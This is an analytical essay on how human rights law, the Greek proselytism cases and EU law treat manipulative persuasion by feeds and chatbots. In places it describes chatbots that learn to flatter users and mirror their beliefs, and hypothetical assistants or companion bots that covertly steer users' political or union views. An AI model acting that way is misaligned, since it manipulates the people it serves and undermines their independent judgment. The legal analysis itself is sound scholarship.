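Lawyers call a person's inner thoughts, beliefs and opinions the *forum internum*, and the outward expression of these the *forum externum*. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief by ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, explains that a government may sometimes restrict how people express or act on their beliefs, but may never restrict the beliefs themselves. It also cannot suspend Article 18, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

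Governments usually justify limiting a right by pointing to the harm that exercising it does to others. A march or a refusal to do military service can affect other people, but an unexpressed thought normally cannot. Ligthart (2025), in *What is thought, or what should it be?*, attributes this argument to the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also had a historical reason to protect thought. Writing after the Second World War, they had seen governments suppress dissidents, scientists and "free thinkers", according to Shaheed (2021) in *Freedom of thought*, his report as UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief.

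These are very good reasons never to punish people for what they think, but they apply less neatly to influence. People usually change someone's mind by saying something to them, and speech is an outward act with its own value.

The right to freedom of thought covers thought on all matters, including politics and science, but little else about it is settled. Shaheed reports that the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, has decided complaints about freedom of thought under other rights, with one possible exception, and that the European Court has also avoided the subject. He suggests that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from being punished for them, and from "impermissible alteration" of them, and that it may also require states to create good conditions for thinking. He divides impermissible alteration into three categories: coercion,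 direct modification of the brain without consent, and manipulation. He proposes four factors for identifying manipulation, including consent and concealment.

### What counts as coercion

The clearest cases of coercion are threats of violence or criminal punishment. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), its guidance on Article 18, says that states may not use these to make people keep, abandon or change their beliefs. It also rules out policies with "the same intention or effect", such as restricting access to education, medical care or employment. People with non-religious beliefs have the same protection.

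A government that admitted only party members to university would therefore coerce belief even if no official threatened a student. This definition is broader than Nozick's, which requires someone to communicate a threat. It is closer to Wertheimer's question of whether a person has a reasonable choice, since few people can be expected to give up schooling or medical treatment for the sake of an opinion. The word "effect" also means a government cannot defend such a policy by saying it had another aim.

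The Covenant's drafters reasoned that coercion "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion". Shaheed quotes this and notes that international human rights law has no single definition of coercion. National definitions vary, but they generally require force or a threat, which may be unspoken, that makes the victim immediately and reasonably afraid of the consequences. Shaheed concludes that the line between persuasion and coercion has to be assessed case by case, considering the context and the person.

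Article 18(2) mentions only religion and belief, but scholars argue that it extends to thought. They reason that people form beliefs by thinking, and that the Committee has already applied the paragraph to conscience, which the text does not mention either.

The drafters' phrase also leaves a gap between persuasion and coercion. A message timed to Ines's low mood is hardly moral or intellectual persuasion, since it appeals to neither her conscience nor her reason. But it may not be coercion either, because it threatens nothing and takes nothing away. Shaheed would assess it as possible manipulation.

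Human rights law probably separates coercion of belief from persuasion case by case, which is not much help to a company designing a chatbot or a legislature trying to regulate one. The European Court's two judgments on religious persuasion give a better idea of what matters in practice.

### Kokkinakis v. Greece

Greece made proselytism a crime in 1938, under the dictator Ioannis Metaxas. The law defined it as an attempt to intrude on the beliefs of someone of a different faith in order to undermine them. The methods it listed were inducements, fraud, and taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". Apart from the references to religion, much of this resembles a modern definition of manipulation.

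Minos Kokkinakis, the applicant in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), was a retired businessman from Crete and a Jehovah's Witness whom the police had arrested more than sixty times. On 2 March 1986, he and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki, whose husband was the cantor at a local Orthodox church. They told her they brought good news, talked about the Swedish politician Olof Palme and about pacifism, and read to her from a religious book. She said they stayed ten or fifteen minutes. Her husband called the police, and the couple spent the night at the station.

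A criminal court sentenced him and his wife to four months in prison each. The appeal court acquitted her and reduced his sentence to three months, which it converted into a fine. It found that he had analysed Scripture so skilfully that Mrs Kyriakaki, who lacked a grounding in doctrine, could not challenge him. Mrs Kyriakaki had testified that the discussion did not influence her beliefs, but also that she would not have let the couple in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses.

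The European Court held by six votes to three that Greece had violated Article 9. It reasoned that freedom to manifest a religion includes, in principle, the right to try to convince one's neighbour, and that without this right the freedom to change religion would probably remain "a dead letter".

The Court accepted that a state may protect people from "improper proselytism". Its examples, taken from a 1956 report produced under the World Council of Churches, were offering material or social advantages to gain converts, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and even using violence or brainwashing. But it declined to define the term in the abstract. It found that the Greek courts had only repeated the law's wording without explaining what Kokkinakis had done that was improper, and that none of the facts they gave supported the conviction.

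"Improper" covers more than coercion. A church that offers a poor student a scholarship to convert gives her an extra option, and most philosophers would call that an offer rather than coercion. Under the Court's list, a state may still prohibit it.

The judges disagreed a good deal about the fifteen-minute visit. Judge Valticos, dissenting, called Mrs Kyriakaki "the ideal victim" and thought the Convention certainly did not protect such an approach. Judges Foighel and Loizou, also dissenting, wrote of psychological techniques that "amount in effect to coercion". Judge Pettiti, in the majority, would have limited the right to seek converts only where someone tries to coerce a person into consenting or uses "manipulative techniques". Judge Martens also found a violation, but doubted that a state could tell intensive teaching from "spiritual coercion akin to brainwashing". He added that the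 Greek courts had only the vaguest idea of what Kokkinakis had said. Courts would have better evidence of what a chatbot said, because the conversation would leave a transcript.

The Court also held, by eight votes to one, that the Greek law was clear enough to satisfy Article 7, which requires the law to define crimes. Martens dissented, and his worry about how officials might use a vague law seems justified. According to figures that Kokkinakis supplied and the government did not dispute, the police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, and the courts convicted 208 of them.

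### Larissis v. Greece

Five years later, in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the Court let some convictions under the same law stand. The applicants were three air force officers who belonged to the Pentecostal Church, which teaches that all believers have a duty to evangelise. They had tried to convert airmen in their unit and several civilians.

| Whom the officers approached | What happened | Could Greece punish it? | Vote |
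|---|---|---|---|
| Airman Antoniadis | About seven discussions, by his account, with two officers, one of them his commander. He felt obliged to take part. | Yes | 8–1 |
| Airman Kokkalis | About 30 discussions with one officer and 50 with another. Neither commanded him directly. They were polite, but it bothered him. | Yes | 8–1 |
| Airman Kafkas | He asked his commander why he was so peaceful, began reading the Bible and later converted. He denied that anyone had pressed him. | Yes | 7–2 |
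| The Baïramis family and neighbours | One officer preached to them once, after his arrival had calmed a delirious relative. | No | 7–2 |
| Anastassia Zounara | Two officers urged her to convert over about five months, as her marriage broke down. They told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. | No | 7–2 |

On appeal, the Greek military courts had given the officers total sentences of ten to twelve months. They converted these into fines, which the officers would have to pay only if they reoffended within three years.

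The Court based its reasoning about the airmen on military rank. A subordinate may find it hard to rebuff a superior or leave a conversation the superior started, so what would be "an innocuous exchange of ideas" between civilians can become harassment or undue pressure in the armed forces. The Court did not say that every religious discussion between ranks is improper, but these officers had been persistent, and the airmen had felt constrained by their lower rank. There was no evidence of threats or inducements, and the Court accepted that the officers might not have applied the pressure consciously. It also took into account that the penalties were mild and mainly preventive.

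The Court found it decisive that the civilians were not under the same kind of pressure. Nothing suggested that the Baïramis family had felt obliged to listen. Mrs Zounara had first contacted the officers herself, hoping to understand her husband's conversion. She was distressed, but the Court did not find that her mental condition called for special protection, and she eventually broke off contact. The Court awarded 500,000 drachmas each to the two officers whom Greece had wrongly punished for approaching civilians.

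The content of the message mattered little. Greece could not punish someone for telling a woman in the middle of a marital crisis that the devil had her children. It could punish someone for telling an airman about miracles in Larissa, a less frightening message, because the airman was less free to end the conversation.

This seems right as a general principle, but the Court applied it unevenly. Judge van Dijk thought a subordinate's own evidence should be able to rebut the assumption of undue influence. Kafkas had said he started the discussions and nobody pressured him, while the main evidence to the contrary came from his father, who had not been there. The majority deferred to the Greek courts on this point, although it had not deferred to them about the civilians. Van Dijk has the better argument, because a state that assumes a junior airman could not have changed his religion freely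 denies him the freedom it claims to protect.

The Court's treatment of Mrs Zounara's case is also open to question. It took her eventual decision to leave as evidence that the officers had not put improper pressure on her. But she left only after developing psychological problems, and people sometimes escape improper pressure. Judges Valticos and Morenilla would have upheld these convictions too, partly because an officer's uniform may impress civilians. Judge Repik objected that Greek law did not distinguish between preaching to soldiers and preaching to civilians, so he did not see how the officers could have known that only the former would be illegal.

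### From the air force to a chatbot

The people doing the persuading brought both cases, so the Court had to decide whether Greece was allowed to punish them, not whether it was required to protect the people they approached. *Larissis* therefore establishes that a state may restrict pressure that falls well short of a threat, but not that anyone violated the airmen's freedom of thought, or even that the officers coerced them.

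Most users of a feed or a chatbot are in the same position as the civilians. The operator may know a great deal about Ines, which gives it an advantage over her, and it may decide everything she sees in the app. But unlike a commanding officer, it cannot order her to keep reading, and she has no reason to fear it will punish her for closing the window.

The analogy works much better when the chatbot belongs to someone who has power over the user. Suppose an employer requires its staff to use an AI assistant that also argues, politely and often, against joining a trade union. The staff cannot do their jobs without it, and they may suspect that managers read the conversations. They are in much the same position as the airmen. The assistant's courtesy would not help the employer's case, since Kokkalis said his officers were courteous too. Nor would it help if an employee had raised the subject,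 since Kafkas had also done that. A lack of intent to pressure anyone would not necessarily help either, which matters because software can learn to apply pressure without anyone planning it.

A companion chatbot is harder to classify as persuasion or coercion. Someone who relies on it every evening may find it very difficult to leave, though nobody is making her stay. *Larissis* gives her limited support, because the officers' five months of visits to Mrs Zounara, who was distressed, did not justify punishing them. But the Court left open whether a person in a worse condition would need special protection. The officers had also not caused Mrs Zounara's distress, whereas a company may have designed its chatbot to make users dependent. A state that restricted religious or political persuasion by such a chatbot could reasonably argue that its users were less free to leave than Mrs Zounara was.

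Repetition alone does not settle whether persuasion has become coercion. Kokkalis sat through about eighty discussions, and software could raise a subject eighty times in a week at almost no cost. The Court treated persistence as improper when it was combined with rank, but it didn't say how much would be too much between equals.

### The cost of absolute protection

Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so any interference with it is forbidden, however good the reason. Shaheed points out that parents, advertisers and governments influence people's thoughts all the time. If every such influence counted as interference, a parent could not coax a child into eating vegetables. Ligthart gives the further examples of compulsory schooling, psychiatric treatment in prison and the duty of witnesses to tell a court what they remember. The threshold for interference therefore has to be high, or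 courts would soon make exceptions to a right that is supposed to have none.

One way to raise it is to define "thought" narrowly. The European Court has repeatedly said that Article 9 covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". An intention to vote for a particular party is the kind of thought the Court has placed in the forum internum. Ines's opinion that she could use more storage would almost certainly not qualify.

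Bublitz objects that the Court developed this test in cases about outward behaviour, where there are good reasons to be strict because a believer may be seeking an exemption from rules that everyone else must follow. Ligthart replies that Article 9 protects thought only as an inner matter, so when the Court applies the test to "freedom of thought", it can hardly mean anything but inner thought. He is probably right about the text, though he concedes that the Court has never used the test to decide a case about inner thought. The test would also give odd results for manipulation. A gambler's conviction that the next spin will win is neither cogent nor important, so a casino could produce it by any means without engaging Article 9.

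Bublitz favours the other way, which is to define "thought" broadly and require the interference to be serious. Article 3 of the Convention already works like this. It prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment absolutely, but applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. Less severe treatment may still breach Article 8, the right to respect for private life, but a state can sometimes justify it.

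Ligthart and van de Pol (2025), in *Freedom of thought*, suggest three factors for setting a similar threshold:

- the mental effects of the interference and the method of producing them
- the victim's vulnerability
- the context

ODIHR's summary of this proposal suggests that a court applying the factors could ask how severe the effects were, and whether the method undermined or bypassed the person's control over her own thoughts. The court would pay particular attention to children, elderly people, people with mental disabilities and people in detention, and to imbalances of power such as those in the workplace.

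The list leaves out purpose, although the European Court considers it under Article 3. In *The Right to Mental Privacy*, Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) deliberately leave purpose out of a related proposal about revealing people's thoughts. They argue that the right would no longer be absolute if a good enough purpose could excuse an interference. By the same logic, a government could not defend a severe interference by saying that its chatbot was steering people away from extremism.

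These proposals were written to address brain scanning and brain stimulation of offenders, so applying them to chatbots takes some guesswork. The Sunday-night message exploits a vulnerability, but its effect is small and Ines is an ordinary customer who can say no, so it would fall far below any plausible threshold. A detainee who had to talk for hours every day to a chatbot designed to change his politics would have a strong case on all three factors. A companion chatbot that draws a lonely fifteen-year-old into an extreme movement over a year falls between these two cases. It might reach the threshold, but no court has held that it does.

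To some extent, this only moves the balancing of interests to an earlier stage, since judges who think an interference was justified can always find that it was not severe. But Article 3 is open to the same criticism, and few people think it would be better to let governments argue that torture was proportionate.

The more serious problem for algorithmic influence is that courts measure severity one person at a time, so an individual right with a high threshold is badly suited to small effects spread over many people. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on X's algorithm moved opinions only slightly on average. Probably none of the participants suffered anything a court would call severe, but a shift of that size across a whole electorate could matter a great deal.

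Rights that allow exceptions may be more useful, because their thresholds can be lower. In *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, Ligthart proposes a right against "significant" mental interference that states could limit with good reason. The right to privacy is better established. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen cite the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who considers that merely generating and collecting data about someone's identity, family or life affects this right. Ines would therefore probably do better to complain that the company inferred her mood than that it changed her mind.

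### Who has to comply

The Covenant and the Convention bind states, so Ines cannot take the storage company to Strasbourg and could bring a complaint only against her own state. As Shaheed explains, states have duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. A government must not coerce people's beliefs itself, and its duty to protect also requires it to act against private companies that threaten their rights.

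It is unclear what this requires in practice. A state can hardly be in breach every time a company influences someone improperly, just as it does not violate the right to life whenever one person kills another. Ines would have to show that her country's laws or authorities had failed to protect her adequately. ODIHR considers existing governance inadequate for dealing with the influence of AI companies and recommends mandatory human rights impact assessments throughout an AI system's life.

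The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say that businesses should avoid infringing people's rights, check for harm they may be causing and help to put it right. But the principles are not a treaty, and a person could not sue a company simply for ignoring them.

A state that does act must respect freedom of expression. Article 10 of the Convention protects people who receive information and ideas as well as those who impart them. A user who asks a chatbot for the strongest case for converting to Islam or leaving the European Union has her own interest in hearing the answer, even if lawyers may dispute whether that answer is the operator's speech. Kokkinakis told the Court that a society would be one of "silent animals" if it kept people from being influenced by others' thoughts.

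Article 10 allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary to protect other people's rights. The Greek cases suggest how a legislature might draft one. A law against chatbots that "take advantage of naïvety" would repeat the words Greece used against Jehovah's Witnesses, and officials could use it against any group whose views they disliked. A law that stopped employers from using compulsory work software to canvass their staff's religious or political beliefs would restrict much less speech, and it would have the same justification the Court accepted for the airmen.

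## What does human rights law say about deception, vulnerability and unequal power?

A law to protect people from manipulative software in general, not just their employer's, would have to describe manipulation better than the Greek law did. Shaheed's 2021 report on freedom of thought offers four factors that could help: consent, concealment, unequal power and harm.

The factors are one expert's proposal. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, appoints special rapporteurs such as Shaheed to investigate and advise, but they cannot make law. Shaheed wrote that case-by-case assessments "could consider" the factors, described the list as non-exhaustive and gave no formula for combining them. No court or government has to use the factors, though a judge with little other guidance might.

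### Consent, concealment and unequal power

To assess consent, Shaheed asks whether the person agreed to the practice, openly or tacitly, and whether she did so freely and with enough information. Ines plainly consented to the smoking app that predicts her cravings. The storage company might point to terms of service she accepted years ago, which mention "personalised offers". But she can't have known that those words covered an estimate of her mood, so her consent was hardly informed. Consent can also be informed without being free. Someone may understand exactly how a company profiles her and agree because losing her account would cut her off from her clients.

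To judge concealment, Shaheed asks whether a "reasonable person" would be aware of the intended influence. An advert or a government campaign should be recognisable as one, and a platform should tell users when and why it displayed or removed something. This standard avoids Klenk's objection that manipulation shouldn't depend on how alert the target is. If most reasonable customers would miss the reason for the Sunday-night timing, it doesn't matter that one unusually suspicious customer guessed it.

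The phrase "intended influence" can be hard to apply when software has found the timing by trial and error, because the company intended to sell subscriptions but may never have intended to exploit low moods. A court could still ask whether a reasonable customer would know what kind of method the company was using. This seems the better reading, since the customer is equally unaware of the method whether or not the company intended to exploit low moods.

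An imbalance of power does not by itself make an influence impermissible, or almost everything a large platform does would be. Shaheed also asks whether the influencer uses its power to promote one narrative and exclude others, and whether it does so in a limited, transparent and consistent way that the recipient can readily change or appeal. X's users can switch to a chronological feed, which counts in the company's favour, though perhaps less than it seems to. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off did not reverse the opinions of people who had used it for a long time.

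### Why harm is disputed

Some of the commentators Shaheed discusses use intended or actual harm to distinguish impermissible manipulation from permissible influence. Others think harm makes manipulation worse but does not have to be proved. In their view, an influence that undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even if the result is widely considered good.

Suppose a health ministry runs a chatbot that secretly plays on parents' guilt until they vaccinate their children. If manipulation requires harm, the ministry has probably done nothing impermissible. Without that requirement, it may have violated a right that has no exceptions, and it could not justify the violation by pointing to the lives it saved. That result is drastic enough to give governments a good reason to want a harm requirement. Shaheed mentions official nudges towards organ donation as an influence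 that may not often raise human rights concerns.

But the harm requirement works badly for opinions. A judge can establish that Ines lost money on a subscription she didn't need. To find that a feed harmed someone by making her more conservative, the judge would have to decide that conservative opinions are bad for her, and a court that protects freedom of thought should not do that. Harm is therefore more useful as an aggravating factor. A high threshold of severity, like the one Bublitz favours, can protect the milder official nudges without requiring a court to evaluate anyone's beliefs.

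### Children

Shaheed suggests that the importance of each factor may depend on who is involved. When digital filtering influences children's thoughts, a court might give priority to the imbalance of power. Within a family, it might require harm before calling an influence impermissible. Parents always have power over their children and often conceal things from them, so a test based on power or concealment would condemn ordinary upbringing. A platform has no comparable responsibility for raising a child, and its commercial interests may conflict with the child's.

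This would let lawyers for the lonely fifteen-year-old whom a companion chatbot draws into an extreme movement focus on the operator's control over the conversation, without having to prove lasting psychological damage. Shaheed also mentions that people with mental disabilities typically receive extra protection.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the UN's treaty on children's rights, has gone further than Shaheed. In its General Comment 25 (2021), it asks states to identify and ban digital practices that "manipulate or interfere with" children's freedom of thought, such as emotional analytics and inference. It also asks them to ensure that automated systems are not used to influence children's behaviour or emotions.

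Taken literally, this would prohibit a reading app that praises a child for finishing a book. The Committee presumably meant systems that work against children's interests, but a legislature would need to state that limit. The general comment would cover the Sunday-night message if Ines were fourteen. The company would be inferring a child's emotional state in order to change her behaviour, and it would not matter whether storage is a serious enough subject to count as thought.

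General comments carry more authority than a rapporteur's report because they come from the committees that states set up to monitor the treaties. They interpret the treaties but are not treaties, so a state that ignores one does not automatically break the law. It will still have to explain itself when the committee next reviews its record.

### Voters

Another General Comment 25, which the Human Rights Committee adopted in 1996, covers the right to vote under Article 25 of the Covenant. It states that voters should be able to form opinions independently, free of violence, compulsion, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind".

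The Committee lists manipulation separately from compulsion, so coercion doesn't need a broader meaning to cover it. It also doesn't require manipulation to leave voters worse off, which avoids having to decide which political opinions are harmful. Article 25 protects the free expression of the electorate's will, so it is better suited than freedom of thought to addressing small effects on many people.

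The Committee did not define "manipulative interference", which is a weakness. Campaigners try to influence voters, often through fear or flattery, and the Committee can't have meant to prohibit most campaigning. An advert written in a style that suits extraverts is probably lawful if people can see who paid for it. A party that secretly paid for a chatbot to give voters apparently neutral advice would have a much weaker defence. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, an adviser with a hidden aim lost most of its influence once people could see the aim and the tactics.

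### Privacy and inferences

The right to privacy applies earlier, when a company infers something about a person and before it tries to influence her. Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life.

Freedom of thought also includes some protection for mental privacy. The Human Rights Committee has said that no one can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. The storage company's software inferred Ines's mood from how she typed, without requiring her to disclose it, and it is debatable whether that counts as compelling her to reveal a thought.

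Some scholars would extend freedom of thought to search histories, notebooks and the contents of phones, arguing that people do part of their thinking with them. Shaheed observes that this would complicate the work of the justice system. If a phone's contents had absolute protection, the police could never search it, even with a warrant and good evidence of a murder. Privacy law already covers such records, whether or not they count as thoughts, and avoids this problem by allowing justified exceptions.

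Absolute protection makes more sense when a government punishes people for what it believes they think. Shaheed says this may violate freedom of thought even if the government is wrong about what they think. This matters for software because most of the people a mood detector flags may not be in a low mood, and most of the people flagged by a system that looks for political extremists could likewise not be extremists. A student who loses her university place because a system flagged her as an extremist has a complaint whether or not she holds extremist views.

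Privacy law does little about manipulation that needs no personal information, such as a chatbot that flatters every user equally or a website that hides its cancellation page from everyone.

### Mental integrity

A right to mental integrity seems to fit these cases better. Article 3(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union gives everyone the right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. Unlike the general comments, the Charter is binding, but it applies only to the EU's institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. Shaheed notes similar wording in the American Convention on Human Rights and in the constitutions of Serbia and Switzerland. Some scholars read the right to mental integrity as a right against significant interference with a person's mind without their consent, including manipulation.

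The wording of Article 3 is promising, but courts have not developed it in this direction. Shaheed wrote in 2021 that the relevant courts had yet to elaborate on the point. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, likewise found comparatively little case law on the Charter right. The rest of Article 3 concerns medicine and biology, including consent to treatment and a ban on selling organs, which may be one reason few people have thought of applying it to a newsfeed. The Article 3 right is qualified, so a court could recognise a fairly mild interference and then ask whether the state had a good reason to permit it. In a suitable case, this would give judges more flexibility than freedom of thought does.

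### What the newer instruments add

In February 2019, the governments of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, adopted the *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*. The declaration warns of a threat to people's right to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems. It asks states to hold public debates on where to draw the line between "permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation". It suggests that manipulation may be subliminal, exploit vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroach on "the independence and authenticity of individual decision-making".

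The ministers' description nearly combines the philosophical accounts based on hidden influence, vulnerability and autonomy. It connects these with "or", so an influence could fit the description without being hidden. The ministers also looked beyond personal data and asked states to consider protections that go further than existing privacy law. One of their concerns was political redlining, in which a party campaigns only to the people it is most likely to influence. Someone whom every party ignores learns less about the election than the people they campaign to, even though she has not been manipulated in the usual sense.

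The declaration does not bind states, and it overstated what was known. The ministers wrote of "accurate predictive knowledge" of individuals while admitting that the effects had been little studied. Later experiments suggest that software is often bad at inferring people's personalities, and that giving a chatbot personal data about someone beforehand adds little to its influence in conversation.

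The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it. It requires activities throughout the life of an AI system to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also take measures that seek to protect people's "ability to freely form opinions". This gives the 2019 concern some legal force, but each state chooses its own measures, and the convention does not ban any particular form of manipulation.

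A Council of Europe committee's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) divides the making of a chatbot into three layers and identifies different risks in each. Developers first train a base model on large amounts of data. They then adapt it to follow instructions and suit people's preferences, during which it can learn to flatter users and mirror their beliefs. Finally, they build a product around it, often with a memory of past conversations that can influence later replies. The committee warns that these effects can reinforce each other. For example, a chatbot trained to please people will be better at it if it remembers what each of them likes.

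In its guidance, the committee recognises that product design can influence people "intentionally or not", so a developer can't answer its concerns by saying that the flattery was unintended. The committee also treats an echo chamber of agreement as a potential threat to the right to hold opinions, even if every reply is polite and the user enjoys it. But the guidance is advisory and covers only freedom of expression. It doesn't cover privacy or children's rights, although a companion chatbot with a long memory raises concerns about both.

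ODIHR's 2025 brief approaches the same technology through freedom of thought. It describes thought as an activity that should proceed unhindered, and warns that treating it only as something inside the head makes the right too passive. On this view, states have a duty to create conditions in which people can think, which could include access to varied information. The brief leaves open when mental privacy and integrity need absolute protection from interference and when the qualified protection given to privacy would be enough.

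Experts on free expression from the UN, the OSCE, the Americas and Africa were less cautious in October 2025. Their *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* states that AI which undermines human autonomy or creativity "unacceptably intrudes" on people's absolute right to form opinions without manipulation. This can't be right as a general rule. Someone who lets a chatbot write all her birthday poems may become less creative, but her government does not breach an absolute right by allowing it. Without a threshold for how much influence counts as a breach, governments would either be unable to respect the right or find it easy to ignore.

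In her final report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, in June 2026, Irene Khan focused mainly on power. She argued that a few governments, platforms and AI companies increasingly control the digital information environment, which threatens people's ability to form independent opinions, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of 'Crisis of Expression'* (2026). She also warned that chatbots can form manipulative relationships with children. She opposed blanket age bans on social media as potentially disproportionate and ineffective, and wanted companies to build safety into their products instead.

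Shaheed considers the relationship between one influencer and one person, while Khan looks at the whole market. Her proposals include data portability, which would let people take their data elsewhere, and interoperability, which would let them communicate across competing services. Either would help someone in Ines's position more than a warning label, since a customer who can move 40,000 photographs in an afternoon is much harder to pressure. Both would do less about the Sunday-night message, because a competitor could learn to send the same one.

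At a press conference transcribed in the United Nations' *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, Khan said that the public "no longer even control their own freedom of opinion". The experiments don't support such a broad claim. In the longest one, altering people's feeds for six months barely changed polarisation. Her argument about power is stronger, because a company that can change what billions of people see should be accountable for that power even if most of the changes have little effect.

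A draft Human Rights Council resolution, published by Media Rights Agenda (2026), expresses concern that generative AI increases "the speed and scale of information manipulation". Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* reports that the Council has also asked the UN's human rights office for a comprehensive study. "Information manipulation" here mostly means spreading falsehoods, which overlaps only partly with exploiting how a particular person makes decisions.

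### Should freedom of thought cover online manipulation?

*Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom of Thought* (O'Callaghan and Shiner, 2025) argues that the right should be extended because freedom of thought protects mental autonomy, which covert online influence undermines. An influence would interfere with the right only if it affected a person's mental autonomy "in a sufficiently global manner", which excludes isolated tricks. The table applies the proposed criteria to three invented cases.

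| | Sunday-night message | Companion chatbot with a hidden political aim, used for a year | Employer's assistant that openly argues against a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the influence or its source hidden? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the person vulnerable, or at a disadvantage in knowledge or power? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it target a serious kind of thought, or mental processes central to acting autonomously? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
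| Was it frequent or long-lasting? | No, if it happened once | Yes | Yes |

These results seem sensible for the storage company and the companion chatbot. The employer's assistant is a harder case, because a test that requires hidden influence would not cover the employer, even though its staff are less free to end the conversation than most people who are manipulated in secret. Such a test therefore also needs a rule for open pressure by someone with power over the listener, as the *Larissis* case suggests.

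The proposal differs from Shaheed's factors mainly in that it includes duration and the kind of thought at stake, and does not treat harm as a separate factor. It fits an absolute right better because it excludes trivial cases without requiring judges to decide whether a person's new opinions are good for her.

O'Callaghan and colleagues think the right could be powerful in appropriate cases, but they discuss several reasons for doubt. One reason is that other rights may already protect the same interests. Freedom of expression covers receiving information as well as sharing it, privacy gives people room to think, and the prohibition of torture covers the worst attempts to break someone's mind. Consumer law can ban a sales trick without requiring proof of how it affected a customer's thinking. This is a considerable advantage because thoughts are hard to observe, and a person whose thinking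 has been impaired may be unable to report it.

This objection is persuasive for most commercial manipulation but weaker when the manipulator is a government. Consumer law generally doesn't apply to a ministry that secretly steers citizens' political opinions, and the ministry may be able to justify interfering with their privacy on national security grounds. The right to freedom of thought is absolute and would not permit that justification, so it may be most valuable against states.

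A more serious worry, raised by O'Callaghan and colleagues, is that the right to freedom of thought could chill expression. If the right is absolute, it should always override the speaker's right when speech impermissibly alters a listener's thoughts. They add that people often think by talking, so a restriction meant to protect one person's thoughts might obstruct someone else's. For example, a user who tests a repellent argument on a chatbot may be working out why it is wrong.

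Governments could also use the right to freedom of thought as an excuse to control information. Shaheed reports warnings that governments might use a duty to create an "enabling environment" for thought to justify propaganda and re-education campaigns. A government could block foreign chatbots on the ground that they manipulate its citizens, then offer one of its own. ODIHR mentions programmes against extremism, which also aim to protect people from bad influences, among the ways states have interfered with freedom of thought. Khan argues that regulation can be used to suppress lawful speech unless it is independent, transparent and consistent with human rights standards.

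O'Callaghan and colleagues also ask whether the concern about big data, AI and brain technology is partly a moral panic, like the 1950s fear that gory comics turned children into delinquents. They note that a much-cited study claiming to detect suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91 per cent accuracy involved only 34 people. The comparison is fair to some claims about profiling but less fair to conversational AI, where large experiments have since measured substantial changes in opinion. However, nobody has shown that these changes usually impair people's thinking.

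There is a good case for extending the right to freedom of thought to a narrow class of severe and sustained manipulation, but a weak one for making it the main protection against manipulative software. If the right were broad, either courts would make exceptions and it would no longer be absolute, or officials would have a reason to restrict almost any effective speech.

### What courts have decided

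As of 2025, no court was known to have held that algorithmic manipulation violated freedom of thought. ODIHR's brief from that year reports little case law on the right at all.

Courts have had opportunities to develop it. Shaheed gives *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999) as an example of the European Court avoiding the subject. The authorities had members of an alleged sect held in a hotel for about ten days while others tried to "deprogramme" them. The Court found that Spain had violated their right to liberty and saw no need to examine freedom of thought, conscience and religion separately.

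Shaheed identifies one possible exception at the Human Rights Committee, a 2003 decision about South Korea. South Korean prisons had run an "ideology conversion system", which offered inmates better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced their political opinions. The Committee found a violation of Articles 18 and 19 together with the prohibition of discrimination. The decision shows that inducements can be coercive when the person offering them controls the listener's freedom. It is far more helpful to a prisoner whose parole depends on what she tells a chatbot than to a customer who can close an app.

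The law on freedom of thought may stay undeveloped because people win their cases under other rights. The Human Rights Committee has twice found a violation of freedom of expression and then decided that it didn't need to consider freedom of thought. If Ines persuaded a court that her country had failed to protect her privacy, she could win without the judges deciding whether the Sunday-night message had interfered with her thoughts.

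## Which manipulative practices do consumer, data and AI laws forbid?

Unlike human rights treaties, which bind states, ordinary legislation can bind the storage company directly. If Ines lives in the European Union, four laws might cover the Sunday-night message: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The AI Act carries the highest fines of the four, but its ban on manipulation is the hardest to violate.

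### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits anyone from selling or using an AI system professionally if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
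4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two days after it took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on interpreting it. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as non-binding on its page *Prohibited practices*, so a court could disagree with them.

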